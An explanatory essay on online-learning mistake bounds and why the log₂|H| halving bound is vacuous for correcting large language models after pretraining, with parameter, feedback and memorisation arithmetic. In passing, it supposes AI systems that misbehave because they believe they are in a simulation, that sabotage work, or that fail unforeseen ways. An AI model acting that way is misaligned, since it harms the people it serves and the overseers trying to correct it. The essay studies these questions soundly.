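# Are logarithmic mistake bounds meaningful for neural networks with billions of parameters?

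## What is a mistake bound, and why is it logarithmic?

A mistake bound is an upper limit on the total number of wrong predictions a learning algorithm can make, whatever order its inputs arrive in. The idea belongs to online learning, the branch of learning theory that studies algorithms that learn as they predict, with no separate training period. Its best-known result concerns a learner that starts with a finite list of possible rules and discards each rule that makes a wrong prediction. If this learner predicts by majority vote of the remaining rules, it makes at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the length of the list. The limit is 10 mistakes for 1,024 rules and 20 for just over a million.

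The result looks much weaker for neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The parameters can be set in so many ways that even the logarithm of the number of possible settings is in the billions. People who hope to make an AI system safe by correcting its failures one by one have the most reason to care whether such a high bound is still useful, because they need the failures to run out.

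### Prediction in rounds

Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988) set out the model that most later work follows. Learning proceeds in rounds. In each round, the learner receives an input, predicts the answer, and then sees the correct one. Srebro's *Computational and Statistical Learning Theory* uses the example of a spam filter, which labels each message as it arrives, after which the user tells it whether the message was spam. Mistakes count in every round, including the first.

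A hypothesis is a rule that gives an answer for every possible input. "Spam if the message contains the word *free*, otherwise not" is a hypothesis. The hypothesis class, written H, is the set of hypotheses that the learner considers possible at the start, and |H| is the number of hypotheses in it. The target is the hypothesis that gives the correct answers. If the target is in H, the problem is realizable.

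A mistake bound is an upper limit on the number of errors a given learner can make. It must hold even when an opponent who knows exactly how the learner works picks the target and the sequence of inputs to cause as many errors as possible.

The class H must exclude some rules, or the learner can do no better than memorise. In Srebro's argument, H contains every possible rule and there are n possible inputs. The opponent presents the inputs one by one and declares each prediction wrong. Some rule in H agrees with all of those declarations, so the opponent's answers are allowed, and the learner has made n mistakes. With infinitely many inputs, the mistakes may never stop.

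### The halving algorithm

Suppose H is finite and the problem is realizable. A simple learner predicts with any hypothesis that fits everything seen so far. Each mistake rules out at least the hypothesis in use, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes, or 999,999 for a million hypotheses.

The halving algorithm does far better by letting all the surviving hypotheses vote. Littlestone traced the idea to several earlier authors, the oldest of them writing in 1972, and gave the proof in the form that textbooks still use. Take questions with two possible answers. The learner predicts whichever answer at least half of the survivors give. If the prediction is wrong, every hypothesis that voted for it is wrong too, and the learner discards them all, so at most half remain. After M mistakes at most |H| / 2ᴹ hypotheses are left. The target never gives a wrong answer, so it never leaves the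 list, and at least one hypothesis always remains. Hence 1 ≤ |H| / 2ᴹ, which rearranges to

M ≤ log₂|H|.

As a small example of the elimination, suppose an AI assistant receives only three kinds of question, about medicine doses, picking locks and household chemicals, and can either answer (A) or refuse (R) each kind. There are eight possible rules. Under the rule ARR, for instance, the assistant answers questions about doses and refuses the other two kinds. The developers want it to answer all three kinds (AAA), and the learner settles tied votes by refusing.

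| Round | Question | Survivors for answering | Survivors for refusing | Prediction | Right answer | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doses | AAA, AAR, ARA, ARR | RAA, RAR, RRA, RRR | Refuse | Answer | RAA, RAR, RRA, RRR |
| 2 | Locks | AAA, AAR | ARA, ARR | Refuse | Answer | ARA, ARR |
| 3 | Chemicals | AAA | AAR | Refuse | Answer | AAR |

After three mistakes, which is log₂ 8, only the target is left. The opponent needed a tied vote in every round to force that many. If five of the eight hypotheses had voted for a wrong answer, three would have survived, and the learner could have made only one more mistake.

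For some classes, the opponent cannot force log₂|H| mistakes because too few of the votes are close. In Littlestone's example, reduced here to eight hypotheses, each hypothesis answers "yes" to exactly one of eight questions and "no" to the other seven. The first vote is therefore seven to one for "no", and if that answer is wrong, the one hypothesis that voted "yes" must be the target. The halving algorithm makes at most one mistake on this class, although log₂|H| is 3. The fewest mistakes that the best possible learner can guarantee on a class is its Littlestone dimension, which can be far below log₂|H|.

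The bound is logarithmic because log₂|H| is the number of times a list of |H| hypotheses can be halved before one is left. Doubling the class therefore adds only one mistake to the bound. Identifying one of |H| hypotheses by a binary number also takes log₂|H| binary digits (bits), so the lecture notes *Machine Learning Theory* describe the bound as one mistake per bit.

Because the bound grows logarithmically, some enormous classes look manageable. Srebro considers all spam filters that fit into a Python program of 100 lines, with 80 characters to a line and 128 possible characters. There are 128⁸⁰⁰⁰ such programs, yet the bound is 8,000 × 7 = 56,000 mistakes, on which Srebro comments "that's nothing!" But the bound leaves out computation, and taking the vote would require working out every program's answer, which no computer can do in general. The bound also doesn't automatically apply to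 more practical learners. Retraining a network until it handles every known failure produces one rule that fits the past examples without any vote, much like the simple learner whose bound is |H| − 1 mistakes.

### More than two possible answers

A language model chooses among a vast number of possible replies, so the most popular answer may have well under half of the votes, but the bound still holds. Suppose n hypotheses remain, of which p voted for the winning answer and c voted for the right one. If the winning answer was wrong, then c ≤ p and c + p ≤ n, so c ≤ n/2, which means at most half of the hypotheses survive. For example, if ten hypotheses split four, three and three, the learner chooses the answer with four votes. If one of the other answers is right, three hypotheses survive. Lecture notes from the University of Washington define the vote this way for any number of labels and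 derive the same bound, log₂|H|.

The argument requires someone to reveal the right answer. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) distinguishes feedback that reveals all the acceptable answers, feedback that reveals one of them, and feedback that reveals only whether the guess was correct. A reviewer who only marks a reply as bad gives the third kind. The learner can then discard the hypotheses that predicted the bad reply but cannot choose among the rest. With k possible answers, *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (2013) gives an algorithm whose mistake bound is 4k log k times the Littlestone dimension. This bound is tolerable for five possible answers but too large to be useful for free text, where k is enormous.

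A different problem arises when many replies are acceptable and the teacher shows only one. A hypothesis is then a rule about which replies count as correct, and a learner that gives a bad reply and sees a good one still can't rule out the hypotheses that accept both. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) constructs classes on which plain majority voting makes nearly half as many mistakes as there are hypotheses. The paper also fixes the algorithm. The new version still discards every hypothesis that rejects the demonstrated reply, but it also doubles the voting weight of those that accept the demonstration and reject the learner's own reply. The learner can do this without knowing whether its reply was a mistake. The total weight never rises, because the learner always picks the reply with the most weight behind it. The target's weight starts at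 1 and doubles at every mistake, but it can't exceed the total, which starts at |H|, so M is again at most log₂|H|.

### Why a finite count appeals to people who repair AI systems

Developers already work in something like rounds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. We can't conclude from such a cycle alone that the process will ever end, since each repair might be followed by another unexpected failure.

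A mistake bound would settle that worry, because each failure would reduce the number that could still occur. In software engineering, counterexample-guided synthesis can offer a similar guarantee. A program generator proposes a candidate, a checker looks for an input on which it fails, and the generator tries again with that failure on record. Jha and Seshia (2015) note in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that this loop is certain to end when the class of candidate programs is finite, but may not end when the class is infinite.

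Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, an essay from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, argues for applying mistake bounds to AI. It says that training data will always miss some features of the world, so nobody can realistically declare a model finished. A limit on total mistakes is a more modest guarantee that learning theory can often prove. It would even cover bizarre failures, such as an AI that misbehaves because it believes it is in a simulation about to end. Each time the belief proves false, the AI becomes less confident in it, so the belief can cause only a limited number of errors before the AI abandons it.

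A mistake bound limits how many mistakes a learner makes, but not when it makes them. Littlestone pointed out that an opponent can repeat one familiar input for as long as it likes before presenting a new one. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives an example in which the learner has to produce new strings from one of two languages without knowing which. If the languages share n strings, the learner can produce all the shared ones safely and then make its only mistake in round n + 1. Since n can be arbitrarily large, a learner can go a long time without a mistake and still make one later.

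### Whose mistakes?

Applied to AI safety, the theorem has two readings, which differ in what the hypotheses are and in who makes the mistakes.

On the behaviour reading, the AI is the learner, the hypotheses are candidate versions of the behaviour that people want, and a mistake is an action that the AI's overseers did not want. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a version of this in which an AI carries out a series of tasks for a person whose general preferences it does not know. When the AI's plan falls short of what the person would have done by more than a tolerance ε, the person is "surprised" and demonstrates the better course. If d numbers describe the preferences, the number of surprises is at most on the order of d² log(d/ε). The candidates form a continuous region instead of a list that can be halved. The AI acts on the centre of the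 region, and each surprise cuts away part of it. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, also apply Littlestone's framework to a language model's errors on requests it should handle safely.

On the goal reading, the hypotheses are goals that the AI may already have, and the learners are its overseers. They predict what the AI will do, watch what it does, and rule out the goals that would have led it to act otherwise. A mistake is a wrong prediction. A goal counts as a hypothesis in the strict sense only when it comes with an account of the AI's abilities and beliefs, because "wants to maximise profit" does not by itself determine an action.

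One event can count as a mistake under both readings. The failures that OpenAI reported were actions that the company neither wanted nor foresaw. But an event can also count under only one reading. If an assistant refuses a harmless request exactly as its overseers expected, only the AI has made a mistake. If the overseers expect sabotage and get honest work, the mistake is theirs alone and may do no harm. A small bound on one kind of mistake therefore cannot replace a small bound on the other.

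### Conditions, and when a bound is vacuous

Both readings depend on the target being in the class. Dekel and White (2012), in *Introduction and Mistake Bound Analysis*, call this assumption unrealistic because the class may not contain a perfect rule. If it doesn't, the learner may rule out every hypothesis, and the theorem then doesn't bound the number of mistakes.

Someone must also notice every error and label it correctly. A wrong label can eliminate the target itself, and an unnoticed error leaves the faulty hypotheses in place, where they can cause the same error again. According to the Arbital essay, if overseers check a random 1 per cent of an AI's decisions, each counted mistake corresponds to about 100 bad decisions, and a limit of ten mistakes to about 1,000. Counting mistakes also makes sense only while each one is recoverable, an assumption that *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online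 Learning by Asking for Help* tries to remove.

A mistake bound can be true but vacuous, meaning that it is too high to rule out any possible outcome. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of a guarantee that a classifier's error rate will stay below some figure greater than 100 per cent. Similarly, a learner cannot make more than T mistakes in T rounds, so a mistake bound of T or more is vacuous.

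So whether a bound is vacuous depends on how many predictions the learner will make as well as on the class. A learner of 100-line spam filters can make up to 56,000 mistakes under its bound. For a mail provider that handles a million messages a day, this guarantees that at least 94.4 per cent of the first day's predictions will be right, and mistakes on all later days count toward the same 56,000. The bound guarantees nothing to someone who will receive 40,000 messages in total, because a filter that gets all of them wrong still satisfies it.

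## How many mistakes does the bound allow a large model?

For a neural network, the logarithmic bound is the size of its parameters in bits. For Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model that Alibaba released in 2024, that is about 122 billion mistakes. This bound is low enough to be meaningful for the first stage of the model's training, which supplied trillions of right answers, but it is hundreds of thousands of times too high to be meaningful for the corrections that people make afterwards.

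### Counting the networks

If parameters could take any value on a continuous scale, there would be infinitely many possible networks, and the logarithm would be infinite too. But a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, b, which can represent at most 2ᵇ different values. A network with N parameters therefore has at most 2ᵇ × 2ᵇ × … × 2ᵇ = 2ᴺᵇ possible settings. Each setting becomes a hypothesis once we fix how the network turns its output into a reply, for example by always choosing the most probable next word. Different settings may behave identically, so 2ᴺᵇ is the most hypotheses there can be. Taking the logarithm gives

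M ≤ log₂(2ᴺᵇ) = Nb.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) lists 7,615,487,488 parameters for Qwen2.5-7B. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the developers released the model in a format that uses 16 bits for each parameter. The bound is therefore 7,615,487,488 × 16 = 121,847,799,808 mistakes, or about 1.2 × 10¹¹. Those bits would fill a 15.2-gigabyte file, and the number of possible parameter settings would have about 37 billion digits.

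Other reasonable ways of counting give similar answers. Qwen's model card lists 6.53 billion parameters without the embeddings (the tables that convert between pieces of text and numbers), which lowers the bound to 104 billion mistakes. Storing each parameter in 8 bits would halve the bound. But a 16-bit network could have only 3,500 parameters before its bound exceeded the 56,000 mistakes for Srebro's 100-line spam filters.

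Larger models have much higher bounds. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its bound is 16.6 trillion mistakes. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi's announcement, so its bound is 44.8 trillion. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters to process any one piece of text, but the bound counts all 1.04 trillion because different inputs use different parts of the network.

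### Pretraining supplies trillions of answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). Each token is one round of prediction in the theorem. The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

Qwen2.5's pretraining data contained 18 trillion tokens. If some setting of the parameters predicted every one of them correctly, the halving algorithm would make at most 122 billion mistakes on them, an error rate of 0.68 per cent. This would be an impressive guarantee, since a blind guess from the model's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would almost always be wrong.

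The bound limits the error rate over T tokens to Nb/T. At 16 bits per parameter, this is below 100 per cent only if the training data contains more than 16 tokens for every parameter. Qwen2.5-7B had about 2,400 tokens per parameter, but the largest models have far fewer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the parameter and token counts for two DeepSeek models.

| Model | Parameters | Bound at 16 bits | Pretraining tokens | Highest error rate the bound permits |
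|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 122 billion | 18 trillion | 0.68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 4.5 trillion | 32 trillion | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 25.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 78% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 16.6 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 100% (vacuous) |

For Kimi K2, the bound exceeds the number of tokens, so it guarantees nothing. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro depends heavily on the number format. DeepSeek's model card lists the pretrained version mainly in an 8-bit format, and at 8 bits per parameter the permitted error rate falls to about 39 per cent. The bound is therefore informative about pretraining for small models trained on a lot of data, but much less so for the largest models.

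The 0.68 per cent applies to the halving algorithm, whereas actual training gradually adjusts a single network, so the figure does not estimate how often Qwen2.5-7B mispredicts a token. Also, no setting of the parameters can predict every token, because two documents can start with the same words and continue differently. Kimi K2's training loss was still above 1 after 15.5 trillion tokens, whereas it would be zero if the model always gave the right token a probability of 100 per cent.

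### Human corrections number in the thousands or millions

After pretraining, developers train the model towards the behaviour they want, using far less data. The Qwen team fine-tuned its models on over a million examples of good replies, then trained them on about 150,000 preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse reply to the same request. Both people and automated systems reviewed these pairs, so fewer than 150,000 reflect human judgement alone.

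Other datasets are of similar size. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a set of 106,000 requests with replies labelled safe or unsafe, and 66,000 preference pairs that DeepSeek generated by prompting another model. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses 60,000 preference pairs, only 12,000 of which have critiques derived from human ones. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a larger public dataset for training and testing, with 385,000 preferences inferred from Reddit users' votes on comments.

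Safety tests produce even fewer corrections, because only failures count. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites an earlier test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 gave 59 unsafe answers and GPT-4o gave 79, before anyone had checked them by hand.

By contrast, users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the figure.

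The table compares these amounts with the bound for Qwen2.5-7B. Several come from other models and are only examples of how much feedback a developer might have.

| Source of feedback | Amount | Bound of 122 billion, divided by the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 pretraining tokens | 18 trillion | 1/148 |
| ChatGPT prompts in one day | 2.5 billion | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 fine-tuning examples | over 1 million | about 120,000 |
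| Preferences inferred from Reddit votes | 385,000 | 316,000 |
| Qwen2.5 preference pairs | 150,000 | 812,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 safety labels | 106,000 | 1.1 million |
| *EnGRICH* pairs with human-derived critiques | 12,000 | 10 million |
| Unsafe answers from GPT-4o in one test | 79 | 1.5 billion |

The bound is vacuous wherever the last column is 1 or more, which is everywhere except pretraining. A learner could get all 150,000 of Qwen's preference pairs wrong and still make only about a millionth of the mistakes the bound allows. The bound guarantees at least one correct prediction on those pairs only if a 16-bit network has fewer than 9,375 parameters.

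We can't assume that pretraining uses up most of the mistakes the bound allows, because pretraining has a different target from the later stage that trains the behaviour people want. In pretraining, the right answer is whatever the text contains next, even when the text is rude, false or dangerous. A network that continues such text perfectly may be a bad assistant, and the halving algorithm would discard a good assistant at its first wrong token. To apply the theorem to the behaviour people want, we therefore have to start again with the full class and the full 122 billion mistakes, unless we can show that the desired network is close enough to the pretrained one for far fewer bits to specify the change.

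### How long could a service keep failing?

ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. If Qwen2.5-7B received as many and answered every one wrongly, it would reach the bound in 49 days. At the same rate, a model the size of Kimi K2 would take 18 years, and one the size of Kimi K3 would take 49 years.

Traffic has probably grown since then. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and in July 2026 BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported more than 1 billion active users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also found that users sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up. But even if daily traffic were four times the 2025 figure, the bound would allow a model the size of Kimi K3 to answer every prompt wrongly for 12 years.

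After 49 days, the bound for Qwen2.5-7B would start to guarantee some correct answers. Over a year at the 2025 rate, the service would handle about 912 billion prompts, so at most 13 per cent of the answers could be wrong. But reviewers would have to correct up to 2.5 billion answers a day for the guarantee to apply.

At a more realistic error rate of one answer in a thousand, with every error corrected, the service would make 2.5 million counted mistakes a day and take 133 years to reach the bound. If reviewers caught only one error in a hundred, it would take more than 13,000 years. A company that repairs failures as they turn up would therefore never reach the point after which the theorem guarantees no more mistakes.

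### A high ceiling is not a forecast

The bound of 122 billion mistakes for Qwen2.5-7B is a ceiling, and the actual number can be anywhere below it. Nor does the bound mean that the model needs that many corrections before it improves. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters would double the ceiling to 244 billion, but nobody would expect the model to make twice as many mistakes.

Experiments by Morris and colleagues show how large the gap can be. They trained the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 mathematical word problems. The model went through the problems three times and wrote four answers to each problem on each pass, so it received at most 90,000 grades, less than a millionth of the ceiling. Its accuracy on separate test problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent when the researchers adjusted only 13 parameters, and adjusting the entire network gave a result within five percentage points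 of that. The grades indicated only whether an answer was right, which is weaker feedback than the theorem assumes.

Learning can be this fast because word problems have a lot in common, so a correction on one tends to help with others. The mistake bound doesn't reflect this because it has to hold in the worst case. It also counts every parameter setting as a candidate, including the vast majority that would produce gibberish.

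The arithmetic shows only that the guarantee is empty, which doesn't imply that the system will keep failing. Whether a particular system keeps failing has to be measured, and measurements differ widely between systems. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, for example, reports tests in which DeepSeek-R1 gave about ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini. A bound of billions or trillions of mistakes is compatible with either system's results.

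Measuring a model's failure rate also has limits. Suppose a model answers 10,000 randomly chosen prompts without failing. By the rule of three, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 prompts in 10,000. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, this could still mean 750,000 failures daily. The estimate also holds only if future prompts resemble the tested ones, and someone trying to make the model misbehave will choose prompts that don't. A mistake bound would cover those prompts too, but it would be useful only if it were low enough.

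## Does the parameter count overstate the number of different behaviours?

The bound of 122 billion mistakes for Qwen2.5-7B is higher than necessary, but probably by less than a factor of ten. It counts every setting of the parameters as a separate hypothesis, even though many settings give the same answers to every input. These duplicates can't cause extra mistakes, because one wrong answer eliminates all of them at once. The bound therefore needs to count only the different functions the network can compute, where a function assigns an answer to every input.

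### Reordering the hidden units

The simplest way to get a duplicate is to swap two hidden units in the same layer. A hidden unit multiplies its inputs by parameters called incoming weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total and sends the output through its outgoing weights to the next layer. If two units trade places and keep their weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order, so the network computes the same function even though its list of parameters has changed. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) credits this observation to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen.

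If no two units in a layer of m units are identical, their m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 orderings give m! different settings that compute the same function. With three units, for example, there are six. Counting these m! settings as one lowers the logarithm of the total count by log₂(m!) bits. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) applies the same reasoning to file sizes: a file that distinguishes between C equivalent settings wastes log₂ C bits.

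For a realistic width, take GPT-2 XL, one of the models that Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained. It has 1.56 billion parameters and 48 layers, each with 6,400 hidden units. By Stirling's approximation, each layer saves

log₂(6,400!) ≈ 6,400 × (log₂ 6,400 − log₂ e) ≈ 6,400 × (12.64 − 1.44) ≈ 71,700 bits.

All 48 layers together save 3.4 million bits. At 16 bits per parameter, Nb is 24.9 billion bits, so the saving is about 0.014 per cent of Nb.

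The saving is also negligible in larger models. A layer of m hidden units can be ordered in m! ways, and m! is less than mᵐ, so ignoring the order saves fewer than log₂ m bits per unit. That is under 20 bits per unit even in a layer of a million units, whereas each hidden unit in a model like Qwen2.5-7B has thousands of weights, which take up tens of thousands of bits.

ReLU networks have a further symmetry. A ReLU unit passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights does not change the function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries of ReLU networks within a broad family of well-behaved transformations. Rescaling removes one parameter per hidden unit, which in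 a ReLU network with GPT-2 XL's dimensions would be 307,200 out of 1.56 billion, or 0.02 per cent.

Treating nearly identical functions as one doesn't reduce the count much either. Deng and colleagues counted how many functions are needed to approximate all the others to within a tolerance ε. For a network with S parameters and H rescalable units, this number grows like (1/ε)^(S − H) as ε shrinks, and they proved that no smaller exponent is possible.

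Rotations save more, but they don't apply to standard transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. Jiajun He and colleagues worked with transformers pruned by an earlier method, which had added matrices that make it possible to rotate the signals inside the network and undo the rotation later. They reduced file sizes by 3 to 5 per cent by not storing the choice of rotation. Even if Qwen2.5-7B had the same symmetry, its mistake bound would fall only from 122 billion to about 116 billion.

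Symmetries don't account for every duplicate. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) distinguishes them from "accidental" equivalences, which hold only at particular parameter values. For example, if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights don't affect the network's output. To account for these duplicates too, we have to count the functions themselves.

### Counting functions instead of settings

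Mathematicians have done this for networks of threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. In *The capacity of feedforward neural networks*, Baldi and Vershynin (2019) define a network's capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it can compute, which is the quantity in the mistake bound.

A single threshold unit with two binary inputs can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions. The exceptions are "exactly one input is 1" and its opposite. The unit's capacity is therefore log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, even though its weights can take infinitely many values.

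The same kind of count works for n inputs. Each possible input divides the weight settings into those that make the unit answer 1 and those that make it answer 0. Together, the 2ⁿ possible inputs cut the space of settings into regions, and all the settings in one region compute the same function. Counting the regions shows there are at most 2 to the power n² functions. The capacity is therefore at most n² bits, and it comes close to this limit when n is large. Since the unit has n weights, that is about n bits per weight.

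For a network with layers of n₁, n₂, …, n_L units, Baldi and Vershynin proved that, under mild conditions on the layer sizes, the capacity is within a constant factor of

Σ min(n₁, …, nₖ) × nₖ × nₖ₊₁,

where k runs from 1 to L − 1. The product nₖ × nₖ₊₁ is the number of weights between two neighbouring layers. Each of those weights contributes about as many bits as there are units in the narrowest layer up to that point.

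This count does not lower the mistake bound for wide networks. A network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output has about a million weights and a capacity of about a billion bits, or 1,000 bits per weight. If each weight has only 16 bits, the network can have at most 2 to the power of 16 million settings, so the number format limits the number of different behaviours much more tightly than the architecture does.

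We can't use the result to count the functions a 16-bit language model can compute, because the model's units are not threshold units and the theorem allows weights of unlimited precision. Experiments can address the question differently, by measuring how much a network can memorise.

### Measuring how much a network can store

A network that can memorise any of 2ᶜ different datasets must be able to compute at least 2ᶜ different functions. Measured storage capacity therefore gives a lower bound on the number of functions, and the parameter count gives an upper bound.

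Morris and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without knowing the sequence, encoding a token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, encoding it takes only 1 bit, and the researchers count the other 10 as memorised. Random data contain no patterns, so the model can save bits only by memorising.

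The number of memorised bits rose with dataset size and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The study covers hundreds of transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity figure comes from models with between 100,000 and 20 million. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubles the bound Nb, but it raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, an increase of 9 per cent. Most of the extra settings therefore added little storage.

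Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured factual knowledge. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, with randomly chosen birth dates, universities, employers and other details, and trained several kinds of transformer on them. They calculated the minimum number of bits a model would need to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 models stored only 1 bit per parameter.

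Rounding these models' parameters to 8 bits didn't reduce how much they could store, but rounding to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter. If some 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B gives all the right answers, we can halve the bound to 61 billion, apparently without losing much of what the model can store.

Measurements from 2026 range more widely:

- Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token experiment on a pretrained model with 2.2 million parameters. Training all of the parameters stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also froze models and trained small sets of added parameters, known as adapters. On Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, smaller relatives of Qwen2.5-7B, adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per added parameter, and the figures were still rising when training stopped.
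- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, it stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.
- Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it can handle new ones. They measured 0.785 bits per parameter, or 0.830 if the fitted line has to pass through zero.

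The low figure in the grokking study probably reflects its training method, which continually pulled the parameters towards zero and randomly switched off some signals. Both make memorising harder. The networks had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, and they had to memorise just one answer per example, compared with a sequence of 64 tokens in the experiments by Morris and colleagues.

Basareh and colleagues found that the width a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. At 49,920 facts, their network stored 2.18 bits per parameter, counting all its parameters. The embedding table, which had a separate row for every entity, made up 99 per cent of them. The figure rises to 152 bits if only the 4,617 parameters in the main body of the network are counted. That is more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold, and the rest of the information was in the embedding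 table.

The table shows what each rate would mean for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Experiment | Data memorised | Bits per parameter | Total for Qwen2.5-7B at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all parameters trained | Random tokens | 3.95 | 30 billion bits |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 27 billion bits |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04–2.19 | 16–17 billion bits |
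| Allen-Zhu and Li | Imaginary biographies | 2 | 15 billion bits |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785–0.830 | 6 billion bits |
| Upper limit from the number format | – | 16 | 122 billion bits |

The lower measurements are consistent with the higher ones, because each shows only what one training method achieved. Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound for this reason. If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for Qwen2.5-7B, the logarithm of the number of functions it can compute lies between 27 billion and 122 billion. An exact count of these functions could therefore reduce the mistake bound by a factor of at most 4.4. At 2 bits per parameter, the factor would be at most 8.

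None of these studies filled a 7.6-billion-parameter model with random data, so the totals are extrapolations from much smaller networks. Tests of real models give the totals some support. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on facts of varying obscurity. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. This shows that larger models hold more factual knowledge, but it doesn't measure their storage in bits.

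Li's results also support counting all the parameters of models such as Kimi K2, which use only some of them for any one piece of text. Among such models, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number in use at one time. Allen-Zhu and Li found that an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge as a model of this kind, which used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time.

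### From memorised answers to forced mistakes

A bound could still be high only because the proof is weak, and some better learner could make far fewer mistakes. Memorisation experiments are evidence against this, because if a network can memorise arbitrary labels, an opponent can choose labels that force any learner to make mistakes.

Suppose a network can fit every possible set of yes/no answers to k questions. Srebro's argument about a class that contains every possible rule then applies to those k questions. The opponent can declare every prediction wrong, and some setting of the parameters will still fit all the answers. The opponent can therefore force k mistakes on any learner, so the Littlestone dimension of the network's class is at least k.

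Learning theorists call the largest such k the VC dimension. Deng and colleagues cite a result that, for networks with N parameters and L layers built from ReLU and similar units, the VC dimension can be at least a constant times N × L × log(N/L), so it can grow faster than the number of parameters. This result assumes unlimited precision. With b bits per parameter, k can't exceed Nb, because fitting every set of k yes/no answers takes 2ᵏ different functions.

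The same limit applies to a proof, cited by Basareh and colleagues, that a transformer needs only about √k parameters to memorise k facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the facts are arbitrary yes/no answers, those parameters must hold at least k bits between them, so each would need about √k bits. With 16-bit parameters, the network needs at least k/16 of them.

The experiments tested only random sets of answers rather than every possible set, but random answers are enough to force mistakes. In the largest experiment by Basareh and colleagues, the answer to each of 49,920 questions was chosen at random from 16,640 entities. A network with about 321,000 parameters memorised them all. But no algorithm that had to predict each answer before seeing it could have got more than about three right on average, even though the class contained a network that answered every question correctly.

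Each of these mistakes reveals many bits, so the number of forced mistakes can be well below the number of stored bits. If Qwen2.5-7B can store 27 billion bits, it can store about 2.5 billion random tokens at 11 bits each, and an opponent could force about that many mistakes. Yes/no answers carry only one bit each, so at the same storage rate the opponent could force up to 27 billion mistakes. Even the lower figure is more than 16,000 times the 150,000 preference pairs that the Qwen team used.

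If the target could be any function the network can compute, neither a more accurate count of those functions nor a better learner will lower the mistake bound to a useful level. A much lower bound requires ruling out some targets in advance or giving some more weight than others.

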